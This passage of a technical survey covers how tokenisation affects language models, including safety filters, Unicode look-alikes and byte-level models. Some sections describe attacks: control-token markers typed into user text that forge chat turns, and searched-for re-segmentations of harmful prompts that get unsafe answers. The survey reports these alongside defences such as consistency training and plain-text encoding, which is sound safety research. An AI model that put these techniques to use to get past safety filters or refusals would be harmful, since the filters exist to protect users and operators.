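| Keyword list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

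The keyword list found nothing in the Hindi sentences because its Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script. It gave Hindi speakers no protection, although it would seem to treat them best if judged by false alarms alone.

These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary messages because the sentences are deliberately difficult. The guard models are also designed to judge requests to a chatbot, not to moderate hate speech.

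Changing a filter's threshold can trade misses for false alarms, so Sabadin and colleagues also measured how well each system ranks the sentences. Their measure, the AUC, is the chance that a random hateful sentence gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. In nine of the languages, the average was 0.65 for a small version of Qwen3Guard and 0.81 for both larger guard models. In Arabic the AUC rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi it stayed at 0.54. Native speakers scored 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi on a comparable measure.

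The larger models therefore widened the gap between languages. The study did not vary the tokenisers, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from tokenisation and how much from a lack of training examples.

### Cleaning the text

Normalising the filter's copy of a message helps more when the developers anticipated how the text would be changed. *Antares-Smaug* (2026) measured how often manipulated inputs misled a model before and after a program cleaned them. The rate fell from 22.9% to 6.5% for the kinds of text the program was built for, but only from 36.8% to 27.0% for sentences it was not built for. A program designed with knowledge of the test cut the rate for unusual Unicode characters from 34.9% to 1.5%, but did not help with every kind of manipulation.

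Cleaning can also damage ordinary text. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives examples from robots that follow typed commands. A spelling corrector whose word list contains "pen" but not "pan" can change "put the pan on the tray" to "put the pen on the tray". Removing punctuation turns "drawer-2" into "drawer2", which may no longer match the drawer's label.

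A safer arrangement is to check both the original and the normalised text, flag the message if either check finds something, and give the chatbot the original. If the miss rates of the two checks are m₁ and m₂ and their false-alarm rates are f₁ and f₂, then

combined miss rate ≤ the smaller of m₁ and m₂

the larger of f₁ and f₂ ≤ combined false-alarm rate ≤ f₁ + f₂

Suppose one check misses 20% of the messages it should catch and raises false alarms on 3% of other messages, while a second misses 10% and raises false alarms on 4%. A filter that flags a message when either check does will miss at most 10% and raise false alarms on 4% to 7%. Compared with the second check alone, the combined filter can't miss more messages, but it can raise nearly twice as many false alarms.

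### Unicode's guidance on look-alikes

For look-alike letters, which normalisation leaves unchanged, Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) describes a separate comparison. It turns each string into a "skeleton":

1. Separate accents from their letters (NFD).
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with the standard look-alike given in Unicode's data. For example, œ becomes o and e, and the digit 1 becomes a small l.
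4. Apply NFD again.

Strings that contain right-to-left writing also need a reordering step at the start. Two strings X and Y count as confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

The Latin word "scope" has the same skeleton as a string of five Cyrillic letters that looks identical to it. The order numbers "A1" and "Al" also share a skeleton, so a program should use skeletons only to compare strings and never to replace the text.

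The guidance is meant for identifiers, such as web addresses and user names, not for ordinary writing. Even for identifiers, the Unicode Consortium warns that checking whether a string has any possible look-alike will flag many legitimate strings, because so many Latin and Cyrillic letters resemble each other. Checking for mixed alphabets can also flag legitimate text. A Russian customer may well write the English word "refund" in a Russian sentence, so the mail sorter would have to check each word separately.

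Removing invisible characters is also risky. Persian uses one of them to stop two letters from joining. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with this character and "names" without it. Some words in Malayalam and Sinhala need such characters too. The Consortium recommends allowing them only where the script requires them.

Skeletons can change between Unicode versions, so a program that stores them has to recalculate them after an update. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Data (Confusables and Identifiers)* (2026) contains the final data for version 18.0.

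### The filter's tokeniser

Using the chatbot's tokeniser in the filter removes one source of disagreement between them, because both models then receive the same tokens. Otherwise, a WordPiece filter may receive only an "unknown" token for a word that a byte-level chatbot receives in full. Even with a shared tokeniser, the two models can interpret the same tokens differently because their training differs.

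A second classifier with a different tokeniser can also be useful. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) runs two safety classifiers side by side and treats disagreement between their scores as a warning. For random sequences, Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, needed about 1.7 times as many tokens as a classifier based on DeBERTa, a text-analysis model. The ratio would probably be different for ordinary text. The paper suggests that this difference in tokenisation makes it harder to mislead both classifiers with the same change, but does not test this.

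The tokeniser can also serve as a filter. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes flagging text with unusually few characters per token, because BPE has few long tokens that match disguised text. The four-merge tokeniser splits "lowest" into 2 tokens, or 3 characters per token, and splits the same word in double-struck letters into 24 tokens, or 0.25 characters per token.

But even undisguised, the Amharic greeting ሰላም can average only 0.5 characters per token. A single threshold would therefore flag many ordinary messages in languages that the tokeniser handles badly. A developer could set a threshold for each language, but the program would have to identify the language first, which is difficult in short or mixed messages.

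### Control tokens in user text

The special tokens that separate the turns of a chat are also called control tokens. Many programs write these markers as text, join them with the messages into one string and tokenise the result. If a user's message contains the same characters as a marker, the tokeniser produces the control token, and the model can't distinguish it from a real boundary. This can happen innocently, for instance when a programmer asks for help with a log file from a chat program.

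Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, checked 256 of the most-downloaded open chat models and found that all their tokenisers by default convert text that matches a control token into that token. Developers usually recommend a setting to turn this off, but 56.6% of the tokenisers still did it with the setting on. The share was 84.7% for Qwen models and zero for those from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The setting covers only tokens that the model's files label as "special", and many files don't give that label to the markers for reasoning and for results from external tools.

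The remedy is to keep user text and control tokens apart from the start. Mistral describes its control tokens as existing only as numbers, with no text that a user could type. Mistral's own software therefore encodes each message separately and inserts the control numbers around it. Yang and colleagues do the same for other companies' models by removing the table that links markers to control numbers from the tokeniser that handles messages. If E(t) is the set of token numbers produced from a message t, and C is the set of control numbers, then

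E(t) ∩ C = ∅

for every possible message. The markers reach the model as ordinary characters, and nothing is deleted.

Filters that remove the markers offer similar protection, but they damage the text. Yang and colleagues compared the methods on ordinary tasks and on requests to copy, name, count or black out the markers in a passage. The figures are averages over five models.

| Treatment of markers in messages | Ordinary tasks | Tasks about markers |
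|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 8.5% |
| Delete them | 89.1% | 2.2% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 89.0% | 23.0% |
| Replace them with look-alikes | 88.6% | 24.1% |
| Encode them as plain text | 88.9% | 59.9% |

Encoding markers as plain text does not stop a model from treating text that merely looks like a boundary as a real one. When the model's instructions only stated the task, a forged user turn still succeeded in 92.8% of tests, down from 99.9% before the change. In another test, which imitated a system message, the success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%.

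The method helped more when the model was also instructed to treat the user's message as data. The success rate of a forged turn then fell from 98.3% to 50.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 99.0% to 23.3% for Ministral 3 8B. The model's response still depends on its training, because plain-text encoding guarantees only which tokens reach it.

### Training a model to ignore the split

A clean boundary between turns doesn't guarantee that a model refuses a harmful request under every segmentation. Wolf and colleagues therefore trained models to answer a re-cut prompt as they answer the canonical one. They built on *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), which trained models to ignore misleading additions to a prompt. The version for segmentations has four steps:

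1. A frozen copy of the model receives the canonical prompt and writes an answer.
2. A program draws eight random segmentations of the same prompt.
3. The model in training receives each re-cut prompt with the frozen copy's answer. At every position of the answer, the program compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.
4. Training reduces the difference for the two segmentations where it is largest. It also includes the canonical prompt, so that the model's normal behaviour changes little.

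The difference at one position is

D = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v))

where v runs over the vocabulary, p is the frozen copy's probability and q is that of the model in training. If the frozen copy begins a refusal with 90% probability and the other model with 50%, then, counting everything else as one alternative, D is 0.9 · ln(1.8) + 0.1 · ln(0.2), or about 0.37. It is zero when the two agree. Another version of the method compares the hidden states at the end of the prompt instead of the probabilities.

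The main experiment used the instruction-tuned OLMo 2 7B and 5,600 prompts, 28% of them harmful requests. The researchers then took 200 other harmful requests and searched for segmentations that would get an unsafe answer. The untrained model gave no unsafe answers to the canonical segmentations of these requests.

| Training | Unsafe answers after the search |
|---|---|
| None | 40.0% |
| Canonical prompts only | 32.5% |
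| Re-cut harmless prompts only | 31.5% |
| Re-cut mixed prompts, matching hidden states | 3.8% |
| Re-cut mixed prompts, matching probabilities | 2.0% |

The rates depend on the classifier that judged the answers. In a hand-checked sample from an earlier run, only 39 of the 56 answers this classifier labelled unsafe were harmful. A different classifier gave lower rates for every model it judged, but its results also showed a large improvement.

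Wolf and colleagues also tested the models on harmful requests containing random wrong letters, which this training had not included. The model without this training answered 19.5% of them unsafely, while the two models trained on mixed prompts answered at most 1% unsafely. This fits Zheng and colleagues' suggestion that models treat words split into tokens in a non-standard way as misspelled words.

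The protection did not reliably extend to attacks that add text to a prompt. OLMo's rate of unsafe answers to one such attack rose from 65.5% to 81.6% after training that matched probabilities, but fell to 45.5% after training that matched hidden states instead.

### Why re-cutting the prompt is harmless in theory

Training on re-cut text could in principle teach a model something false. Wolf and colleagues prove that it doesn't if only the prompt is re-cut. Let Z be the text of the prompt, X the text that follows and t the chosen segmentation of Z. The program chooses t without looking at X, so t contains no extra information about it:

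P(X | Z, t) = P(X | Z)

The average training penalty then has three parts:

average penalty = H(X | Z) + error in the text + penalty for non-canonical output

H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect model. If "yes" follows a certain question 90% of the time and "no" 10%, H is 0.33 nats, however the question is split into tokens. The other two parts can't be negative, and both are zero for a model that predicts the true probabilities and writes canonical tokens. The lowest possible penalty is therefore the same as in ordinary training.

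Re-segmenting the answer would raise that minimum, because the model would also have to predict the segmentation. If "lowest" has nine equally likely segmentations, this adds ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, for that word alone.

The proof applies to the best possible model and does not cover what a short round of training does to a real one. All the trained models lost some accuracy. The table shows the change in percentage points on exam questions (MMLU), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and a test of following precise instructions (IFEval).

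| Model | Training matched | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | probabilities | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | hidden states | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | probabilities | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | hidden states | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | probabilities | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | hidden states | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

The version that protected best against added text therefore also damaged Gemma the most. Comparing hidden states along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt reduced Llama's and Gemma's accuracy much less, but it did not protect Gemma or OLMo against added text.

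Training can also make a model refuse safe requests that merely sound dangerous. Llama's refusal rate on such requests rose from 6% to 19% after it was trained to match probabilities, while OLMo's hardly changed on average. These are small models, and a larger one might be affected less.

### Keeping the topic and losing the refusal

Wolf and colleagues used probes on OLMo 2 to find out why a model that understands a re-cut request may fail to refuse it. One probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, and another sorted harmful prompts into six topics, such as fraud or malware. The researchers trained both probes only on canonical prompts, then applied them to 63 other harmful prompts.

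| Segmentation | Recognised as harmful | Correct topic |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by the search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

The random segmentations had as many extra tokens as those from the search, and they damaged both signals. Compared with them, the search weakened the refusal signal much further but made the topic no harder to identify. Always guessing the largest topic would have been right 35% of the time, so the model kept a good deal of information about the topic.

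In a further experiment, the researchers restored the missing signal. They calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, then added it to the hidden states while the model answered 80 re-cut requests that had previously led to unsafe answers. The model refused 78.7% of them, and only 5.0% of its answers were unsafe. With a random change of the same size, 92.5% of answers were unsafe. The model could still refuse, but the re-cut prompts had not triggered the refusal. Adding the signal permanently would be a poor defence, because it also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts.

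The probes also help explain why training on harmless prompts was not enough. This training removed about three-quarters of the distance between the last-layer hidden states of re-cut and canonical harmful prompts, but the first probe still classified only 33.3% of the prompts from the search as harmful, hardly more than before. The distance measures the whole hidden state, but refusal depends on a small part of it, which training on harmless prompts does little to preserve. After training on mixed prompts, the same probe classified 92.1% as harmful when the training matched probabilities and 98.4% when it matched hidden states.

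Harmful prompts alone did not work either. A model trained only on those refused 46.5% of ordinary harmless instructions.

### Testing across spellings and languages

A developer can test a filter or a model on several versions of each message, with common typing errors, capitals and missing accents, and on harmless messages that use the same words. For the mail sorter, these would include messages containing "prefunded" and "non-refundable". Sabadin and colleagues recommend that native speakers write or check the examples, since translated sentences differ from the way people write. They also recommend reporting misses and false alarms separately for each language and dialect, including mixed languages and scripts.

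A small test can make a filter look less accurate in some languages than in others when it is equally accurate in all of them. If a filter has a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and the test has 100 examples per language, the best and worst results will differ by 9.2 percentage points on average through chance alone. With 400 examples per language, the expected gap is 4.6 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting one language with an error rate 10 points higher than the rest, a test needs about 200 examples per language. To detect a difference of 5 points, it needs about 800. Harmful and harmless messages each need this many examples.

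Developers who delete or change knowledge in an open model should also check the result under more than one segmentation, as *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) shows.

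## Ways to make models depend less on the split

Developers can vary the segmentation during training, change the pieces in the vocabulary, or drop the vocabulary and let the model read bytes.

| Approach | What it mainly improves | What it costs | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied segmentations | letter tasks, re-cut text | accuracy on normal text, if the model also has to predict the variants | token premiums, limits of the vocabulary |
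| Different pieces | number of tokens per text | a new vocabulary and further training | letters hidden inside tokens |
| Bytes | letter tasks, noisy text, ends of prompts | more steps or a more complicated model | unequal text lengths, styled letters, counting errors |

### Varying the segmentation in training

Kudo proposed "subword regularisation" in 2018, along with the Unigram tokeniser. The training program draws a segmentation at random according to Unigram's probabilities, instead of always using the most probable one. In the earlier example, if "hug" + "s" and "hu" + "gs" were the only two choices, the program would pick the first about 93% of the time. The second would still appear in training often enough for the model to learn that both spell "hugs".

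BPE has no such probabilities, so BPE-dropout, a method from 2020, skips merges at random. If it skips the merge of "lo" and "w", "lowest" becomes "lo", "w" and "est". The skipping rate only loosely controls how many cuts are added. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a 15-word sentence. Skipping 10% of merges added 0.75 cuts on average, while skipping 50% added 22.

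Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *StochasTok*, proposed a simpler method that works with any tokeniser:

1. Tokenise the text normally.
2. Pick a token at random and, if possible, replace it with two shorter tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same text.
3. Repeat step 2 a set number of times, for example once for every ten tokens in the text.

A model with 50 million parameters was pretrained with StochasTok and then fine-tuned, with ordinary segmentation, on questions such as which of four words contains the most n's. It soon answered almost perfectly. A model pretrained on canonical tokens never reached high accuracy with the same fine-tuning, and BPE-dropout helped less than StochasTok. StochasTok also worked on a model that had already had 30,000 steps of normal pretraining. Another 2,000 steps with StochasTok were enough for that model to learn the letter tasks.

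Addition gave a similar result. A model trained with StochasTok learned to add long numbers and still got nearly every answer right when each digit was a separate token, a format it had not trained on. A model trained only on single-digit tokens got almost nothing right when digits were grouped into larger tokens. These models are small, the largest being an early GPT-2, and the letter tasks needed specific fine-tuning.

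### Which segmentations to train on

StochasTok favours some segmentations over others. With two splitting attempts on "lowest", it is twice as likely to produce "lo", "w", "es", "t" as either of the other two four-token segmentations, because two different orders of splits lead to it. It can also miss some segmentations. Steger and colleagues give the example of "revolution", which a vocabulary may allow to be split into "re", "vol" and "ution". StochasTok can produce that segmentation only by first producing "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary.

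They therefore tested two methods that choose segmentations more evenly. One keeps StochasTok's typical number of cuts per token but chooses evenly among the segmentations with that number. The other, Uniform-k, chooses evenly among segmentations of the whole text and can also move a canonical cut. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the letter questions with each method, making about one extra cut for every ten tokens, then tested the model on random segmentations.

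| Segmentations in fine-tuning | Accuracy, canonical | Accuracy, random |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical only | 94.0% | 64.2% |
| StochasTok | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| StochasTok with even choice | 94.8% | 86.0% |
| Uniform-k | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Training with more cuts removed nearly all of the remaining drop. The difference was even larger when a program searched for the segmentation most likely to cause an error. Accuracy fell to 6.1% for the model trained on canonical tokens, but only to 69.6% for the best model trained with Uniform-k.

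A weaker version of the remedy needs no training. Steger and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten solved examples in the prompt, followed by a randomly segmented question about letters. The model answered 70.3% of questions correctly when the examples were in canonical tokens and 81.8% when StochasTok had re-split them. On six ordinary multiple-choice tests, the gain was at most about three percentage points.

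The large gains all come from tests on the same kind of question as the fine-tuning. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a harder test, in which they fine-tuned Qwen 3 8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested it on the same type of question in many languages. One version of the training set contained 30 copies of each question with different segmentations, and another contained 30 identical copies with the canonical segmentation.

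| Fine-tuning | Canonical | Random segmentation | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 66.0% |
| 30 canonical copies | 81.2% | 73.7% | 67.9% |
| 30 varied copies | 81.8% | 74.8% | 69.2% |

The canonical copies alone account for more than half of each gain, although Ghosh and Jyothi call the varied training an effective remedy. The model also got better at the test overall without becoming much less sensitive to the split. It lost 8.5% of its score under random segmentation before the training and 8.6% afterwards.

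### The model writes what it learns to predict

Varying the segmentation in pretraining also varies the tokens the model has to predict, which raises the lowest penalty it can reach, as with the re-cut answers in the last section. Steger and colleagues measured the effect on a 50-million-parameter model trained with one extra cut for every two tokens. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average prediction penalty) on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, which means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 53 equally likely tokens instead of 30.

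The model also writes these variants. In an example from Sims and colleagues, a StochasTok model continues a sentence about a chef by writing "moustache" as three tokens, "m", "oust" and "ache".

Sims and colleagues found no loss on standard tests, but they used far fewer extra cuts than Steger and colleagues, who saw accuracy on easy science questions fall from 37.8% to 33.0%. The solution is to vary only the text the model reads and keep its answers in canonical tokens, as the consistency training in the last section does. This is easy in fine-tuning, where questions and answers are separate, but not in ordinary pretraining.

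There is little evidence that varied segmentations also help with real misspellings. On the TokSuite questions, the model with the higher rate scored 36.2% with canonical tokens, and the normally trained model scored 37.5%. The model with the higher rate did better on keyboard slips (41% against 29%) but worse on contractions such as "we'll" (41% against 59%). There were only a few dozen questions of each kind, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

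### Changing the pieces

Two methods from 2025 let BPE build tokens that cross spaces, such as "of the". SuperBPE first learns ordinary subwords, then lifts the rule against joining words for the last part of the vocabulary. BoundlessBPE joins neighbouring chunks once each is a single token.

Tokens that span more than one word reduce the number of tokens in a text, and in Arnett and colleagues' experiments they made token counts more equal across languages. But they make some other effects of tokenisation worse. With a token for "of the", the model receives one number in place of five letters and a space, and a prompt that ends after "of" now ends inside a token.

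Developers can also build the vocabulary from meaningful parts of words, so that the Turkish "saatteki" becomes "saat", "te" and "ki" instead of the less meaningful pieces Gemma 2 produces. In *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted*, Alqahtani, Nayeem and colleagues (2026) argue for designing the tokeniser and the model together, because BPE often splits words in places that don't match these parts and wastes capacity in some languages.

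The case for better pieces is strongest where the existing rules are plainly wrong, as with the Nepali vowel signs. The case is weaker elsewhere, because none of the 29 tokeniser measures that Lopardo and colleagues tried reliably predicted a model's scores. Building a vocabulary of word parts also requires someone to identify the parts in each language, and a typing error can still break them up. Spelling-aware embeddings keep the same tokens, but they only partly fixed letter counting.

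### Grouping bytes by how hard they are to predict

A model that reads bytes needs no vocabulary beyond the 256 byte values and a few control tokens, but it has to process more positions for the same text. More efficient attention only partly solves this, because most of the computation in a large transformer takes place in the feed-forward layers, which run at every position.

The Byte Latent Transformer, or BLT, runs its large network only once per group of bytes. Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, call these groups "patches". The model forms and uses them as follows:

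1. A separate small model, with 100 million parameters, reads the text and predicts each next byte.
2. At each position, a program calculates how uncertain the prediction is.
3. Where the uncertainty exceeds a set threshold, a new group begins.
4. A small encoder combines the bytes of each group into one list of numbers.
5. The large transformer processes these lists, one per group.
6. A small decoder uses the result to write the next bytes one at a time.

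The measure of uncertainty is the entropy:

H = −Σ p(v) · log₂ p(v)

where v runs over the possible bytes. If one byte has a probability of 99% and another has 1%, H is about 0.08 bits. If 16 bytes are equally likely, it is 4 bits. After the question "Who composed the Magic Flute?", the first letter of the answer is hard to predict, but after the M of "Mozart" the rest is easy. The large network therefore does most of its work where a word or name begins. In "George R.R. Martin", BLT makes the G a group of its own and puts everything after it into a second group.

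Raising the threshold produces longer groups and fewer steps. With groups of eight bytes on average, BLT needs nearly 50% less computation to run than a subword model of the same size. A subword tokeniser is harder to adjust this way because longer tokens require a larger vocabulary.

Pagnoni and colleagues used equal amounts of computation to train a BLT with 8 billion parameters and a subword model with Llama 3's design. BLT averaged 61.1% on seven tests and the subword model 60.0%. However, the researchers lowered BLT's threshold for starting a new group of bytes during the tests, which improved its scores but made it take more steps to process the same amount of text than it had in training. A version of BLT that started a new group after each space used longer groups and scored 58.0%.

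BLT handled noisy text better than the subword model. The researchers altered HellaSwag, a test of choosing the best continuation of a short text, by dropping or repeating letters and changing capitals. The subword model's score fell from 79.1% to 56.9%, and BLT's from 80.6% to 64.3%. But Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as much text, also scored 64.3%, so more data evidently gave a similar benefit.

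### Learning the boundaries

BLT depends on a separate model to find its boundaries. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, describe H-Net, which learns them together with everything else. A small encoder first produces a hidden state for each byte. The model then transforms the current state into a list q and the previous one into a list k, and calculates

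p = ½ · (1 − cos(q, k))

The value of p ranges from 0, when the two lists point in the same direction, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. A new group begins wherever p is at least 0.5, on the assumption that neighbouring states tend to differ where the meaning changes.

Only the states at these boundaries go to the main network. A decoder then spreads the results back over the bytes and predicts the next byte.

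Training such a model is difficult because a boundary is either there or not. A tiny change to the parameters usually moves no boundary, so it gives the training program no hint about which direction is better. H-Net solves this by blending each group's result z with the blended result of the group before it:

blended(t) = p(t) · z(t) + (1 − p(t)) · blended(t − 1)

With p = 1, a group keeps its own result, and with p = 0.5 it takes half of it from the group before. Small changes in p now change the prediction slightly, so training can strengthen useful boundaries and weaken bad ones. A second penalty keeps the average group length close to a chosen value. Without it, the model might make every byte a group, which saves nothing, or make groups so long that they lose information.

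The main network can itself be another H-Net, which combines the groups into larger ones. Hwang and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage versions against a subword model with 1.3 billion parameters. All the models used the same text and roughly the same computation per byte. The "noisy" column gives HellaSwag scores on altered text, where guessing gets 25%.

| Model | Average of seven tests | Noisy text |
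|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 55.5% | 32.3% |
| H-Net, groups at spaces | 57.1% | 39.8% |
| H-Net, one learned stage | 56.2% | 38.6% |
| H-Net, two learned stages | 58.2% | 40.9% |

The two-stage model was the best, but the model that grouped bytes at spaces beat the one-stage model with learned boundaries, so much of the gain in English came from other parts of the design. Learned boundaries mattered more in Chinese, which is written without spaces. On a Chinese test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the two-stage model scored 66.3%, compared with 62.9% for the version with a fixed rule and 59.9% for the subword model.

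The two-stage H-Net's largest gain on noisy text came when the whole test was in capitals. The subword model fell from 58.0% to 43.0%, while H-Net fell only from 62.2% to 61.7%.

Whether two models use equal computation depends on which operations the researchers count. *Bolmo* (2025), which introduces a later family of byte models, criticises a comparison that puts a subword model at 0.42 billion operations per byte, the same figure as in H-Net's smaller experiment. About 0.085 billion of these are for the input embeddings, but looking up a row in a table takes almost no calculation. Without them, the count is about 0.335 billion, so the original is about 25% too high. A fairer comparison would allow a larger subword model, which could reduce H-Net's lead.

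### Converting a subword model

Training a byte model from scratch makes no use of what existing models have learned, so Pagnoni and colleagues built a BLT around the main layers of Llama 3.1 8B and trained it further. It scored 63.7% on the MMLU exam questions, compared with 25.2% for a BLT trained from scratch with the same amount of computation and 66.3% for the original Llama. On easy science questions it scored 66.6%, still far below the original's 83.4%.

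Later conversions lose less performance. The Bolmo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, group their bytes and match or beat comparable subword models at nearly the same speed. After converting a base model, the developers can convert its instruction-tuned version without more training. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes another method, which averaged 58.1% on seven tests with a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with Bolmo's 60.4%.

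In the largest and simplest conversion, Zhang, Tong and colleagues turned Qwen 3.8 27B into a model that reads and writes single bytes (*One Byte, One Token*, November 2026). Its BPE vocabulary already contained a token for each byte, so they deleted nearly all the other tokens, reducing the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. They left the rest of the network unchanged at first, then retrained the whole model for about a week on eight H200 processors.

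The model had to relearn how to get from bytes to words. After the first stage of training, it got all 12 questions that asked for the Chinese equivalent of an English term wrong, though it did well on the tests of English terms. After the second stage, which included a lot of encyclopedia text, it got all 12 right.

Without written reasoning, the finished model showed no detectable loss on four of seven standard tests and lost 4 to 6 points on two others. It improved on letter tasks:

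| Test, without written reasoning | Original | Byte version |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE (English) | 75.2% | 84.0% |
| EXECUTE (Chinese) | 81.6% | 93.9% |
| The researchers' own Chinese test | 54.4% | 64.0% |

The byte version also lost some facts about Chinese characters, such as their pronunciation and number of strokes, and written reasoning did not recover them. A subword model can attach such facts to a character's token, but the byte version has to connect them to a sequence of three bytes.

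The main drawback is speed, because each step takes as long as before but produces one byte instead of about four. On the same processor, the model writes Chinese at about a quarter of the original speed and takes 6.5 times as long to read a prompt of 64,000 bytes. It can also produce invalid UTF-8 if sampling picks a wrong byte in the middle of a character, so the program running it has to guard against this.

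### What remains without a tokeniser

Reading bytes removes some effects completely. A byte model has no rare vocabulary entries to leave under-trained. BLT and H-Net also place each boundary between groups of bytes using only the bytes up to that point, so later text can't change an earlier group. This avoids a problem with BPE, where a prompt that ends with "processin" forces the model into a split it has hardly ever seen.

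Spelling becomes easy, but changing a word's letters does not. These are results from CUTE for the two 8-billion-parameter models that Pagnoni and colleagues trained:

| Task | Subword model | BLT |
|---|---|---|
| Spell out a word | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| Replace a letter | 0.4% | 48.7% |
| Swap two letters | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Delete a letter | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Insert a letter | 7.5% | 7.6% |

BLT can spell nearly every word, but when asked to insert a letter, it fails more than nine times out of ten. Inserting a letter requires a procedure as well as the spelling, as do reversing a word and counting letters, although CUTE doesn't test counting. The table probably exaggerates the subword model's weakness in spelling. The same model scored 0% on yes-or-no questions about whether a word contains a letter, where guessing would score about 50%, so it must often have answered in the wrong form.

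Different characters also remain different when text is split into bytes. A capital L and a small l are still different bytes, and ByT5 did no better than average on styled letters in TokSuite.

Languages also remain unequal. If a model formed groups of the same length in bytes in every language, Burmese would need about 3.5 times as many groups as English for the same content, in line with its byte premium. Learned groups could reduce this difference, because the later bytes of a Burmese character are often easy to predict. But they could increase it, because BLT starts a new group where its small model's predictions are uncertain, and a small model trained on little Burmese will make uncertain predictions more often.

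H-Net's groups averaged 5.8 bytes (about two characters) in Chinese and 7.2 bytes in computer code. Hwang and colleagues trained a separate model for each, so these figures can't show how one model would treat several languages.

BLT translated into English better than the subword model on average, scoring 14.0 BLEU points against 12.1. The score for Bengali rose from 4.7 to 12.7. Amharic rose only from 1.3 to 3.1, and a score of 3.1 is still almost useless. BLT did worse than the subword model when translating from English into Thai and Vietnamese.

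### Commercial models

Leading commercial models apparently still use subword tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's billing and GPT-6.1's split of the Swedish word "mötet" both indicate that OpenAI's models do. Qwen 3.8, which Zhang and colleagues converted, came with an ordinary BPE vocabulary.

Silfverström's token counts suggest that other companies' models don't run on bytes either. Every model needed at least 32% more tokens for Swedish than for English. Swedish text is hardly longer than English in bytes, so the difference would have been much smaller for a company that counted bytes. This evidence is indirect, since a company could bill in one unit and run its model on another, and it doesn't cover every closed model.
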